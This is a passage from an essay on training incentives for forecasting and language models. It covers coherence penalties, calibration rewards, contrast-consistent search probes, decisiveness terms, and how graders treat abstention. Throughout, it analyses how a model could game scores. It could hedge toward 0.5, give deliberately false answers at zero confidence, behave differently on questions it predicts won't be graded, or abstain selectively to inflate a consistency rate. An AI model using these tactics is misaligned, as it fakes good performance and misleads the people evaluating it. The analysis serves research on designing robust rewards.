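The forecaster in the earlier example reports 0.9 for an event and 0.3 for its negation. We assume the event's true probability is 0.8. The table shows the score with a coherence penalty added, which is the arbitrage metric plus r times the expected summed Brier score, so lower is better.

| Reports | Arbitrage metric | Expected Brier sum | Total at r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.42 | r = 1 |
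|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 (unchanged) | 0.067 | 0.34 | 0.067 | 0.101 | 0.210 | 0.407 |
| 0.7 and 0.4 (half hedged) | 0.011 | 0.37 | 0.011 | 0.048 | 0.166 | 0.381 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 (fully hedged) | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.210 | 0.500 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 (repaired) | 0 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.032 | 0.134 | 0.320 |

Full hedging saves 0.067 of incoherence and costs 0.16 in expected Brier score. It therefore beats leaving the reports alone when r is below 0.067/0.16, or about 0.42. Going halfway is better than leaving them alone even when the grader scores every question. (A grader who gave the Brier score ten times the weight would lower the first threshold to 0.042.)

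The repaired pair beats all three alternatives at any r above zero. Hedging is then no longer the best policy, but training may find it first, because shrinkage is probably easier to learn than repair. When r is small, the reward for moving from hedging to repair is also weak. The repaired pair beats 0.5 and 0.5 by an average of 0.18 per scored pair, but the advantage varies by outcome, with a standard deviation of 0.48. It takes about 28 scored pairs for the average advantage to reach twice its standard error. If the grader scores 1% of pairs, that means about 2,800 pairs in total.

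All this assumes that the system can't predict which questions the grader will score, but often it can. A model trained on events that have already resolved may recognise that a question about 2035 is different. On such questions r is effectively zero, so the last two rows of the table tie. Whether the model stays informative then depends on whether the habits it learned on scored questions carry over, which the reward does not influence.

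The chance of being scored must also be unrelated to the outcome. Lehmann describes an adviser who estimates the risk that a firm will go bankrupt, but whom the firm can pay only if it survives. Her best report is zero, whatever she believes. A milder bias can produce hedging. If graders record an outcome with probability r₁ when the event happens and r₀ when it doesn't, the best report under the Brier score is

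$$q = \frac{r_1\,p}{r_1\,p + r_0\,(1-p)}.$$

A forecaster who believes 0.8 should report 0.5 if graders record the failures of an event four times as often as its occurrences.

### When the system chooses the claim

Even when every question has a known outcome, a score can fail to penalise hedging. So far the grader has chosen the claim and the forecaster has only supplied a probability, but a chatbot usually supplies both. Asked for the capital of Australia, it can answer "Paris" with a confidence of 0 and get a perfect Brier score of 0, because the answer is wrong, as predicted. If its best answer has a 40% chance of being right, giving that answer with a confidence of 0.4 has an expected Brier penalty of 0.24. A model trained on this score alone would learn to give a clearly false answer with a confidence of 0 whenever it isn't certain of a true one. This is also hedging, because the model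 withholds its best answer.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, fix this by adding a point for a correct answer. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$c - (q - c)^2.$$

This is the same formula as Chandak and colleagues' version of the Brier score, so a model whose answer has probability p of being right again does best to state p, and its expected score is then p². Because p² grows with p, the model should also give the answer most likely to be right. "Paris" at confidence 0 now scores 0, while the attempt honestly stated at 40% confidence has an expected score of 0.16. Long-shot guesses still score very little on average.

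The logarithmic score doesn't work here, because its penalties are unbounded and can outweigh the point for correctness. With the natural logarithm, an honest answer at p = 0.5 has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer at confidence 0 has a reward of 0. The wrong answer has the higher expected reward whenever p is below about 0.65.

Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, leaving many questions without the information needed to answer them. The model was almost as accurate as one trained in the ordinary way, with rewards only for correct answers (62.1% against 63.0%), but its expected calibration error was 0.03 rather than 0.37. On mathematics problems, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10, again with almost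 no loss of accuracy. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its HotpotQA error only to 0.34.

The improvement in calibration looks more impressive than the gain in information. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always gave a confidence of 0.621 would have no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.235, compared with 0.21 for the trained model. The trained model's confidence partly separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.69, while the ordinarily trained model's confidence was at chance.

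The reward still requires a reference answer for every training question. To see what happens without one, Damani and colleagues tested the HotpotQA model on six other question sets not used in training. Its calibration error there was 0.21, compared with 0.40 for the original model and 0.46 after ordinary training. The model did not start hedging on these questions. When it gave several incompatible answers to the same question, its confidences in them often added up to more than 1.

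## Informativeness penalties and their tradeoff with coherence

Designers who have no reference answers usually reward decisiveness by adding an informativeness penalty. The best-known example is a method that reads a model's internal activity instead of its output.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to learn what a language model takes to be true even when its output is false. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe on the model's internal activity. It turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". The probe gives these the probabilities p and p′, and training minimises the average over all questions of

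$$(p + p' - 1)^2 + \min(p,\ p')^2.$$

The formula uses no labels. Its first term is the squared negation gap, which a probe can bring to zero by outputting 0.5 every time. Burns and colleagues added the second term, the confidence term, to rule this out.

| p and p′ | Squared gap | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
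| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The confidence term isn't enough on its own either, since a probe could bring it to zero by giving both statements a probability of 0.

With both terms, answering 0.5 is the worst of the four options instead of one of the best. But like any score computed without outcomes, the formula gives an honest 0.5 the same 0.25 penalty as an evasive one, and even an honest 0.8 gets a larger penalty than a false claim of certainty.

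Burns and colleagues justify the term as an expression of the law of excluded middle, by which every statement is either true or false. This justification seems to me too weak, because the law concerns the truth of statements rather than how sure anyone should be of them. In terms of probability, it requires that "A or not A" have a probability of 1, and a forecaster who gives each of the two 0.5 meets that requirement.

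The term was still a sensible choice for the questions Burns and colleagues had in mind. The questions in their ten datasets had definite answers, such as whether a film review was positive, and the method assumes that the model can tell which answer is correct. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models, compared with 67.2% for reading the answer from the model's output, after correcting for a bias toward one label, and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. Reversing all of a CCS probe's answers leaves the loss unchanged, so they used whichever reading of the probe was more accurate. They left calibration and questions without clear-cut answers to future work.

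### What the confidence term does

Removing the confidence term lowers accuracy more than its stated purpose would suggest. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested this with Llama-2-7B on five datasets where CCS works well. Accuracy was 87% to 100% with the full method, 81% to 100% with only the confidence term, and 60% to 70% with only the consistency term.

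They then blocked the 0.5 solution in a different way, by fixing the length of the probe's weight vector so that it couldn't shrink to zero, and by removing the directions in which the model's activity didn't vary at all. With the consistency term alone, the probe still scored only 58% to 74%. Ruling out answers of exactly 0.5 is not enough, because the probe can use a direction in which the activity barely varies. This has much the same effect as shrinking the weights: all the answers lie close to 0.5, so any two add up to about 1 whatever the questions were.

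The confidence term prevents noncommittal answers by drawing the probe toward directions with a lot of variation, which need not have anything to do with truth. Schouten and Bloem looked for the direction with the most consistent contrast between the two answers in COPA, a dataset of questions about everyday causes and effects. The direction they found separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones. The next direction seems to have tracked truth, since it picked the right answer 70% of the time. Penalizing indecision therefore doesn't let the designer choose which distinction the probe becomes decisive about.

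### Decisiveness with more than two answers

The expression min(p, p′) has no obvious counterpart when a check involves three or more questions. Hess and Levine propose replacements that start from the coherent answers nearest to the ones given. One is the entropy of the most uncertain distribution that would produce those answers:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \Big(-\sum_j \pi_j \log \pi_j\Big),$$

where πⱼ is the weight on world j, as in de Finetti's theorem. Training would minimise this entropy, which for an event and its negation falls from 0.69 at even odds to zero at certainty.

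When the three questions are A, B and "A and B", the measure rates a less attentive forecaster as more decisive. The coin-flip forecaster answers 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, and the most uncertain distribution consistent with those answers gives all four combinations equal weight, for an entropy of log 4, or 1.39. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to all three without reading them gets only 0.69, because those answers accidentally commit it to the more decisive forecast that A and B will either both happen or both fail to happen.

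Hess and Levine also propose rewarding distance from the least decisive coherent answers, which come from giving every world equal weight. These are the coin-flip forecaster's answers. Rewarding distance from them makes sense because no coherence check can detect hedging toward them. However, the size of the reward depends on the direction in which the logarithmic distance is measured, and Hess and Levine allow either. The reward for certainty about a simple event is log 2 in one direction and infinite in the other.

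Like min(p, p′), all these terms favour certainty whether or not the forecaster has grounds for it.

### Why the best answer is a corner

For shrinkage, with the simplest choice of terms, no weight on a reward for decisiveness balances the pull toward 0.5 and leaves a forecaster's answers roughly where they were.

Take the squared gap as the coherence loss, and subtract m times the sharpness, measured from 0.5 as before. For the answers 0.9 and 0.3, the squared gap is 0.04 and the sharpness is (0.16 + 0.04)/2 = 0.10. Scaling the answers' distances from 0.5 by k multiplies both terms by k², so the total loss is

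$$0.04k^2 - 0.10\,m\,k^2 = k^2\,(0.04 - 0.10\,m).$$

The sign of the bracket determines which k minimizes the loss. If m is below 0.4, the loss is lowest at k = 0, which is total hedging. If m is above 0.4, the loss falls as k grows, so the best answers are the most extreme ones the forecaster can give. Here k can go up to 1.25, where the first answer reaches 1. If m is exactly 0.4, every k gives the same loss.

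| Answers | Squared gap | Sharpness | Total at m = 0.3 | Total at m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 (k = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 and 0.4 (k = 0.5) | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.003 | −0.003 |
| 0.9 and 0.3 (k = 1) | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.010 | −0.010 |
| 1 and 0.25 (k = 1.25) | 0.063 | 0.156 | 0.016 | −0.016 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 (repaired) | 0 | 0.090 | −0.027 | −0.045 |
| 1 and 0 (certain) | 0 | 0.250 | −0.075 | −0.125 |

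A forecaster can reach the last two rows only by adjusting its answers separately, not by rescaling them together. If it can do that, the penalty helps, because even a small m makes repair score higher than hedging, whereas a coherence check alone scores them equally. But the penalty also rewards the forecaster for going beyond repair. Once the answers add up to 1, moving them further apart keeps the gap at zero and increases the reward until they reach 1 and 0.

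When many questions share the same k, the switch comes where m equals the average squared gap divided by the average sharpness. The informed forecaster on the 100 bills gives answers of 0.8 and 0.2, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1. Its average squared gap is 0.02 and its average sharpness is 0.10, so the switch is at m = 0.2. On a topic where it knows nothing and answers 0.5 with the same errors, the average squared gap is still 0.02 but the average sharpness is only 0.01, so the switch is at m = 2.

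Suppose m is 1 and the model can scale each topic separately. It then correctly moves its answers to 0.5 on the topic it knows nothing about, but it also moves its answers on the bills toward certainty. This brings the informed forecaster close to the dogmatist, whose Brier score was worse (0.20 versus 0.16). The penalty sorts topics by how far the answers are from 0.5 relative to their coherence errors. That ratio may track knowledge in a model that starts out well calibrated, but a confidently mistaken model would also give answers far from 0.5 with small coherence errors.

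### Plotting the tradeoff

A developer who doesn't know the right weight m can train the model with several values and measure each version's incoherence and informativeness on held-out questions. Plotting these measurements against each other should show how much coherence the developer must give up for each gain in informativeness.

With the two squared terms above, the graph would have points at its two ends and none in between. Rescaling 0.9 and 0.3 always gives a squared gap of 0.4 times the sharpness, so the available combinations lie on a straight line. Combinations with the same weighted total also lie on a straight line, with slope m. Unless m is exactly 0.4, the total is lowest at one end of the available combinations, and a tiny change in m near 0.4 moves the result to the other end. At exactly 0.4 all the available combinations tie, so no weight singles out any of the answers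 in between.

Other formulas give smoother curves. If CCS's confidence term has weight w, rescaling 0.9 and 0.3 gives a loss of

$$0.04k^2 + w\,(0.5 - 0.2k)^2,$$

which is lowest at k = 2.5w/(1 + w), up to the limit of 1.25. The best k is therefore 0.23 at w = 0.1, 0.83 at w = 0.5 and 1.25 at w = 1, the weight that Burns and colleagues used. The jump disappears because this penalty already has a slope at 0.5, while the squared reward is flat there. Replacing the squared gap with the logarithmic arbitrage metric, which is stricter near 0 and 1, also helps. With the squared reward for decisiveness, the best k is then zero up to m = 0.4, about a half at m = 0.5, and 1 at roughly m = 1.2.

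A smooth tradeoff curve gives the developer a choice of weights but no reason to prefer one. The weight that leaves probabilities of 0.9 for A and 0.3 for not-A unchanged depends on those numbers, not on whether A is true. If the probabilities are already coherent, such as 0.8 and 0.2, the squared gap is zero and any positive weight pushes them to certainty. A dogmatist, who is certain of every answer whether or not it is true, can achieve full informativeness with no incoherence, which is the best possible result on both measures.

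In practice, researchers have used labels to choose the balance between informativeness and coherence. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) introduced losses similar to the CCS loss that are unsupervised except for one adjustable parameter, and finding its best value required labelled data. In a 2023 project, the research group EleutherAI gave separate weights to decisiveness, consistency under negation, agreement between paraphrases, and a set of labels. It trained probes on easy questions in contexts where a model answered truthfully, then tested them on harder questions in contexts where the model made systematic errors.

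EleutherAI fixed the length of each probe, so changing the loss weights could change the probe's direction but not shrink its answers. All the effects were small. Averaged over the model's layers, the best settings rewarded decisiveness and gave no weight to negation, with an AUC of 0.648, compared with 0.611 for equal weights on the two. The coherence term therefore slightly lowered performance on this test, which a graph of coherence against informativeness would not have shown.

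### Alternatives to rewarding decisiveness

A reward for decisiveness always favours more extreme forecasts. A **fixed target** avoids this by penalising any departure from a chosen sharpness, such as 0.09. On the 100 bills, this would move the shrunk forecaster's 0.6 and 0.4 back to 0.8 and 0.2, but no further. But the developer would need outcomes to know that 0.09 is the right target. A forecaster could also meet the target by tossing a coin for each bill to choose between 0.8 and 0.2, for a Brier score of 0.34. A model that knows nothing about a topic could meet the target only by giving similarly unfounded forecasts.

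Schouten and Bloem argue for measuring consistency relative to the size of the answers. One of their versions is a ratio of variances. For a single pair of answers, the same idea gives

$$\frac{(p + p' - 1)^2}{(p - 0.5)^2 + (p' - 0.5)^2}.$$

This ratio is 0.04/0.20 = 0.2 for answers of 0.9 and 0.3. It stays at 0.2 for every k because shrinkage reduces the numerator and denominator equally, so hedging or exaggerating both answers by a common factor gains nothing. Any coherent pair other than 0.5 and 0.5 scores zero, so an honest 0.8 and 0.2 does as well as 1 and 0. The ratio is undefined at 0.5 and 0.5, and a designer would have to decide separately how to score that pair. The ratio removes the incentive to hedge by a common factor but adds no incentive to report honest probabilities, and a forecaster whose errors don't shrink with its answers would still benefit from exaggerating. When used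 to find a direction for a probe, the ratio performed about as well as CCS on the datasets where CCS was reliable.

A **penalty for distance from the original model** looks better to me than either. Full hedging moves 0.9 and 0.3 by 0.4 and 0.2, an average squared change of 0.10. Repair moves each by 0.1, an average squared change of 0.01, and removes the gap just as completely. So the penalty makes hedging ten times as expensive as repair, without mentioning decisiveness at all. It also leaves an honest 0.5 alone. If the model can only rescale its answers, a distance penalty with weight c gives

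$$k = \frac{c}{0.4 + c},$$

which is 0.71 at c = 1 and moves gradually as c changes. Yuan and colleagues used a term of this kind when they trained a model to revise its forecasts. Its weakness is that it preserves whatever the original model did. If the model already said 0.6 where its evidence supported 0.85, the penalty would help to keep it there.

A small **labelled anchor set** can correct the original model, because it brings in outcomes. As the previous section showed, scoring even a random fraction of the questions makes honest answers the best policy. Adding a reward for decisiveness on top spoils this. Suppose the grader scores a fraction r of the questions with the Brier score, summed over an event and its negation, and also rewards sharpness with weight m. A coherent forecaster who believes p then does best to report

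$$q = 0.5 + (p - 0.5)\,\frac{2r}{2r - m},$$

as long as m is less than 2r and the result doesn't pass 0 or 1. With a tenth of the questions scored and m = 0.05, someone who believes 0.8 should report 0.9. At m = 0.08 they should claim certainty. Once m exceeds 2r, even someone who believes 0.5 should pick a side. If labels are available at all, the developer would do better to drop the decisiveness term and rely on them.

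Dragonevskiy added such an anchor, a squared-error term on statements of known truth, after his earlier runs had collapsed without one. The anchor has to be strong enough relative to the coherence penalty, and the weights that worked for a model with 1.5 billion parameters needed retuning for one with 7 billion. The decisiveness scale on which he compared his models, mentioned earlier, is

$$1 - \frac{H(p)}{H(0.5)},$$

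where H is entropy. He reported it beside the incoherence figures and didn't reward it. That use seems safer. A developer can see from it that a model has drifted to 0.5 or to certainty, and the model has no incentive to raise the number.

### Questions without a right answer

Most tests of these methods use questions that have definite answers, so a bias toward certainty rarely shows. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built a dataset to expose this bias. Half of it is solutions to arithmetic word problems, some right and some wrong, and the other half is political value judgements from liberal and conservative viewpoints, for example on how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method should give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones and middling scores to the political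 claims.

Researchers tested two families of methods on Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model. Unsupervised methods, such as contrast-consistent search (CCS), use no labels. Easy-to-hard methods learn from labelled examples of a much easier task, here comparing the sizes of numbers, in the hope that what they learn carries over to harder tasks.

To compare the two halves, they defined *relative confidence*. Let G be the scores on the arithmetic, P the scores on the political claims, and μ the average of each. Then

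$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}.$$

The denominator is the variance of all the scores pooled together, with each group weighted equally. Suppose a method scores half the solutions at 1 and half at 0. Relative confidence is 100% if the method gives every political claim 0.5, and 50% if it scores half of the political claims at 1 and half at 0. Scoring those halves at 0.9 and 0.1 instead would raise relative confidence only to 61%.

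Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method stayed below 60%, though some did well on the arithmetic, with an AUC above 0.8. A probe did well when Canavan and colleagues trained it on true labels for the arithmetic and a target of 0.5 for the political claims, so the model's internal activity wasn't the obstacle. But this training required someone to mark which questions had no right answer.

A low score can mean that a method is overconfident, or only that it gives the two halves different average scores, which increases the last term in the denominator. A companion post by the same researchers, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), describes both cases. Some unsupervised methods, including CCS, had merely learned to tell arithmetic from politics. Others were overconfident, including one that repeatedly fed the model's own answers back to it as examples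 and ended up classifying all the liberal claims as correct.

This makes the experiment weaker evidence against confidence terms than it first appears. CCS has such a term, but its failure here looks more like the one with pleasant and unpleasant answers in COPA, where a probe picked up the most prominent difference in the data. The method whose output matched the liberal side has no explicit confidence term. To isolate the term's effect, someone would have to vary only its weight, preferably with questions from a single subject. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that their mixture is unrealistic in this respect.

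Political values are also an imperfect substitute for unknown facts. Marking a value judgement as true treats an opinion as a fact, which is a slightly different error from claiming to know something unknown, such as the size of next year's harvest. The probes and prompts were applied to a fixed model, so the results don't show how a confidence term would affect a model during training.

The experiment is evidence that not all labels will keep a decisiveness term in check. One of the methods added a supervised loss on the number comparisons to the CCS loss, much like the anchor set described above. But every comparison of two numbers has a definite answer that the model can easily work out, so the supervised loss never penalised it for being confident. An anchor set needs to include questions on which confident answers are often wrong.

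## Abstention when graders reward consistency or punish errors

An informativeness penalty can't be applied when a system says "I don't know", because the system has given no probability that could be judged indecisive. The grader therefore needs a separate rule for scoring missing answers, and that rule largely determines how often abstaining scores better than answering.

### What a missing answer does to a consistency score

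Suppose a grader asks whether a port will close next month, whether it will stay open, and whether it will shut. A system that answers "I don't know" to all three is consistent, because its answers to the claim and the negation don't conflict, and its answers to the two wordings of the claim are identical. An honest person who didn't know would answer the same way, since someone who doesn't know whether the port will close can't know whether it will stay open. A grader who checks only for contradictions has to pass the system, even if it gives the same answer on every other topic.

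Many graders leave abstentions out of the total. Suppose a system would pass 60 of 100 consistency checks if it answered them all, and it correctly predicts 30 of its 40 failures. If it abstains on those 30, its pass rate rises from 60% to about 86% (60 of 70).

| How the grader treats abstentions | Answers everything | Abstains on those 30 | Abstains on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| As passes | 60% | 90% | 100% |
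| Leaves them out | 60% | 86% (60 of 70) | undefined |
| As failures | 60% | 60% | 0% |

A system that skipped 30 checks at random would stay at about 60%, so the rise to 86% shows that it can predict its own failures. But it hasn't become more consistent on any check. When the grader leaves out abstentions, skipping any check that is less likely to pass than the current average raises the average, which makes more checks worth skipping. The system scores best by answering only the checks it is most confident of passing, even if there is only one.

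Counting abstentions as failures removes the incentive to abstain. But an honest "I don't know" then scores as badly as a contradiction, so the system might as well guess.

### The answering threshold

A grader can choose something between these extremes by giving +1 for a pass, −c for a failure and 0 for an abstention. If s is the chance of passing, answering has an expected score of s − c(1 − s), so the system should answer when

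$$s > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

The threshold is 0.5 for c = 1, 0.75 for c = 3 and 0.9 for c = 9. If failures are not penalized, the threshold is zero and the system should always answer.

Under an accuracy grader, s is the chance of being right. Under a consistency grader, it is the chance of agreeing with oneself, which can lead to quite different decisions. Suppose a model answers the same yes-or-no question twice, each time with an independent chance a of being right. It agrees with itself if it is right both times or wrong both times, so

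$$s = a^2 + (1-a)^2.$$

The table assumes c = 3 and a model that can estimate both chances.

| Chance of being right | Chance of agreeing | Best policy for accuracy | Best policy for consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.905 | answer | answer |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | answer | abstain |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | abstain | abstain |
| 0.05 | 0.905 | abstain | answer |

The consistency grader silences a model that is right 80% of the time and rewards one that reliably repeats a misconception.

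### Accuracy graders reward guessing

Ordinary accuracy tests have the opposite fault of favoring guesses over abstention. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that if a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, any guess with some chance of being right has a better expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still rate "I don't know" below an answer containing factual errors.

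The journal successor to that paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), shows how penalizing errors can change a ranking. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and didn't answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but with an error penalty of c = 1 it scores −0.56 per question against −0.05 for GPT-5-mini. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%, so its lower accuracy in the first test came from abstaining and not from knowing less.

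Grading for accuracy encourages models to answer too often, while grading for consistency encourages them to answer too rarely if abstentions pass or are ignored. For accuracy tests, Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors or the confidence threshold in the question. A model could then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, as students do on exams with negative marking.

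They also tested a rule that uses self-agreement as a clue to accuracy. A model answers each question twice and gives its first answer only if it judges that the two agree. With GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, and right answers from 49% to 42%, so most of the withheld answers were wrong. But self-agreement, like coherence, could become a less reliable sign of accuracy once developers trained models for it. Even without such training, the wrong answers given to 14% of questions passed the agreement test.

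### Do models follow a stated penalty?

Kalai and colleagues found that four frontier models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but still answered too often. Without the agreement rule, all four scored worse at c = 3 and c = 9 than a system that never answers.

Other models hardly responded to penalties for wrong answers. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. On school mathematics, medical and graduate science questions, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time while getting more than 10% wrong. The choice of questions may partly explain the difference from the SimpleQA result, since SimpleQA asks for obscure facts that a model can more easily recognise as unfamiliar.

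Even when abstention rises under such a rule, the model may be responding to the wording rather than the numerical threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated these effects using 12 checkpoints (saved stages of training) from four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each checkpoint answered 500 short factual questions under different thresholds, with or without the added instruction "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

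At a threshold of 0.75, the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Abstention had little room to rise above 90%, but without the line the stricter threshold lowered it by 5.5 points. Some checkpoints declined a question at one threshold and then answered it at a stricter one, which a model with fixed beliefs would never do if it followed the rule. Across five thresholds, such reversals affected 13.5% of questions on average and 40% for the worst checkpoint.

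The checkpoints' poor estimates of their own accuracy can't be the whole explanation. In a separate test, Moon showed each checkpoint one of its own answers, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give that answer. On a scale where ignoring the threshold scores 0 and following it exactly scores 1, the checkpoints averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better on this test, but their decisions about ordinary questions still barely changed with the threshold.

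With the extra line, the checkpoints answered only 7% of questions at a threshold of 0.5 and got 82% of those right. Moon compared this with a threshold applied outside the model. He asked the model how likely its answer was to be correct, adjusted that probability using labelled questions, and released the answer only if the result exceeded 0.5. This policy answered 46% of questions and got 71% of those right. It scored 0.092 points per question more than never answering, compared with 0.025 for the extra line. But it depended on having labelled questions similar to the ones being answered. At a threshold of 0.75, a version adjusted on one trivia dataset and used on another did worse than never answering.

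### Training models to abstain

Since instructions had so little effect, Mohamadi and colleagues put the penalty into the training reward. Their method, reinforced hesitation, gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −c for a wrong answer. They trained a separate model for each value of c, first using 80,000 logic puzzles in which some people always tell the truth and others always lie. Without a penalty, the small model Qwen3-1.7B got about 15% wrong and almost never abstained. Penalties of 1, 2 and 5 brought wrong answers below 2%. The models trained with these penalties abstained on 5–10% of the easier puzzles and 60–95% of the harder ones, so they had learned to distinguish easier puzzles from harder ones.

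At c = 10, the model's abstention rate on easy puzzles reached 97% around step 80 of training, then fell to 10% by step 300. At c = 20, the model abstained on everything and never recovered. This was a failure of training rather than the best response to the reward. The confidence threshold for answering at c = 20 is about 0.95, so a model that could identify its surest answers would have earned more reward by giving them.

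On competition mathematics, the larger Qwen3.5-4B gave slightly fewer right answers under a mild penalty and far fewer under a severe one. The last three columns show the points these results earn under the scoring formula, per 100 problems.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 88.6 | 77.2 | −25.4 |
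| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% | 87.6 | 81.4 | 25.1 |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 62.9 | 60.1 | 35.4 |

The mild penalty removed almost half of the errors and lowered accuracy by one percentage point. Under the severe penalty, the model withheld about three right answers for every wrong one, which is worthwhile only if errors are very harmful. A single model trained with the penalty stated in its prompt responded weakly to it. Its abstention rate varied by 8 points across the range of penalties, compared with 34 points for the separately trained models.

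The model could solve many of the problems it had abstained on. When Mohamadi and colleagues repeated each logic puzzle up to 64 times until the c = 1 model gave an answer, its share of right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) kept the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 and varied the reward r for abstaining. The model should then answer when its chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2. They trained two small models on four-option medical exam questions and tested them on only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

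| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen-3-4B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

Neither model abstained at r = −0.5, which makes sense because a random guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right. Granite also benefited from abstaining at r = 0.3. It earned a reward of 0.3 per question, while its untrained version would have earned about −0.06 by answering everything. Qwen cut its wrong answers from 32.5% before training to 10.3%, but its right answers fell from 67.5% to 48.0%. It lost nearly as many right answers as wrong ones, whereas random abstention at the same rate would have removed about twice as many right answers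 as wrong ones.

Reward has no effect on a response that a model never tries. On open-ended mathematics, Granite said "I don't know" to 0.03% of problems before training and to none after training with r = −0.25. Jha and colleagues then fine-tuned it on examples in which 30% of the answers, chosen at random, read "I don't know", before training with r = −0.5. After this, it abstained on 39% of problems, got 35% right and got 26% wrong, while the original model got 46% right and 54% wrong. A model that rarely abstains may therefore be slow to learn that abstaining passes a consistency check, but teaching it to abstain for good reasons also makes this easier to learn.

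Learned abstention can also be fragile. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to abstain at stated thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. When tested at 0.75, the model answered 1% of questions, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised that share to at least 93%.

### Interval probabilities as partial abstention

A forecaster who doesn't want to either give a single probability, such as 0.8, or abstain can give an interval, such as 0.7 to 0.9. The lower number is the most the forecaster would pay for a bet that returns 1 if the event happens, and the upper number is the least they would accept to sell the same bet. A single probability is an interval with no width. The interval from 0 to 1 is the numerical version of "I don't know", since it commits the forecaster to nothing.

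The statistician Peter Walley set out the theory of such intervals in a 1991 book. Dragonevskiy restates one of its results: no bettor can guarantee a profit against a set of intervals if and only if some coherent set of single probabilities fits inside them. For example, probabilities of 0.9 for an event and 0.3 for its negation are incoherent. If the forecaster widens them by 0.1 each way, to 0.8–1 and 0.2–0.4, the coherent pair 0.8 and 0.2 fits inside and the answers pass. The midpoints are still 0.9 and 0.3, so someone who looked only at the midpoints would not see the hedging. The widening needed, 0.1, equals the profit a bettor could have guaranteed against the original pair under the fixed-price arbitrage metric.

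A forecaster who answers with probability intervals can still fail a coherence check. For example, one who gives 0.8–0.9 for an event and 0.3–0.4 for its negation will pay 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.10 for two bets that together return 1, a sure loss of 0.10. But answering 0 to 1 on every question always passes, because every coherent set of probabilities fits inside those intervals. The forecaster will buy bets only at 0 and sell them only at 1, so nobody can make a sure profit from the trades.

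A score for intervals must discourage unnecessary width without penalizing honest ignorance, which is difficult even when outcomes are known. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no score consisting of a single real number can be strictly proper for intervals in the way the Brier score is for probabilities. They constructed a strictly proper alternative that uses more than one number, with later numbers breaking ties in earlier ones.

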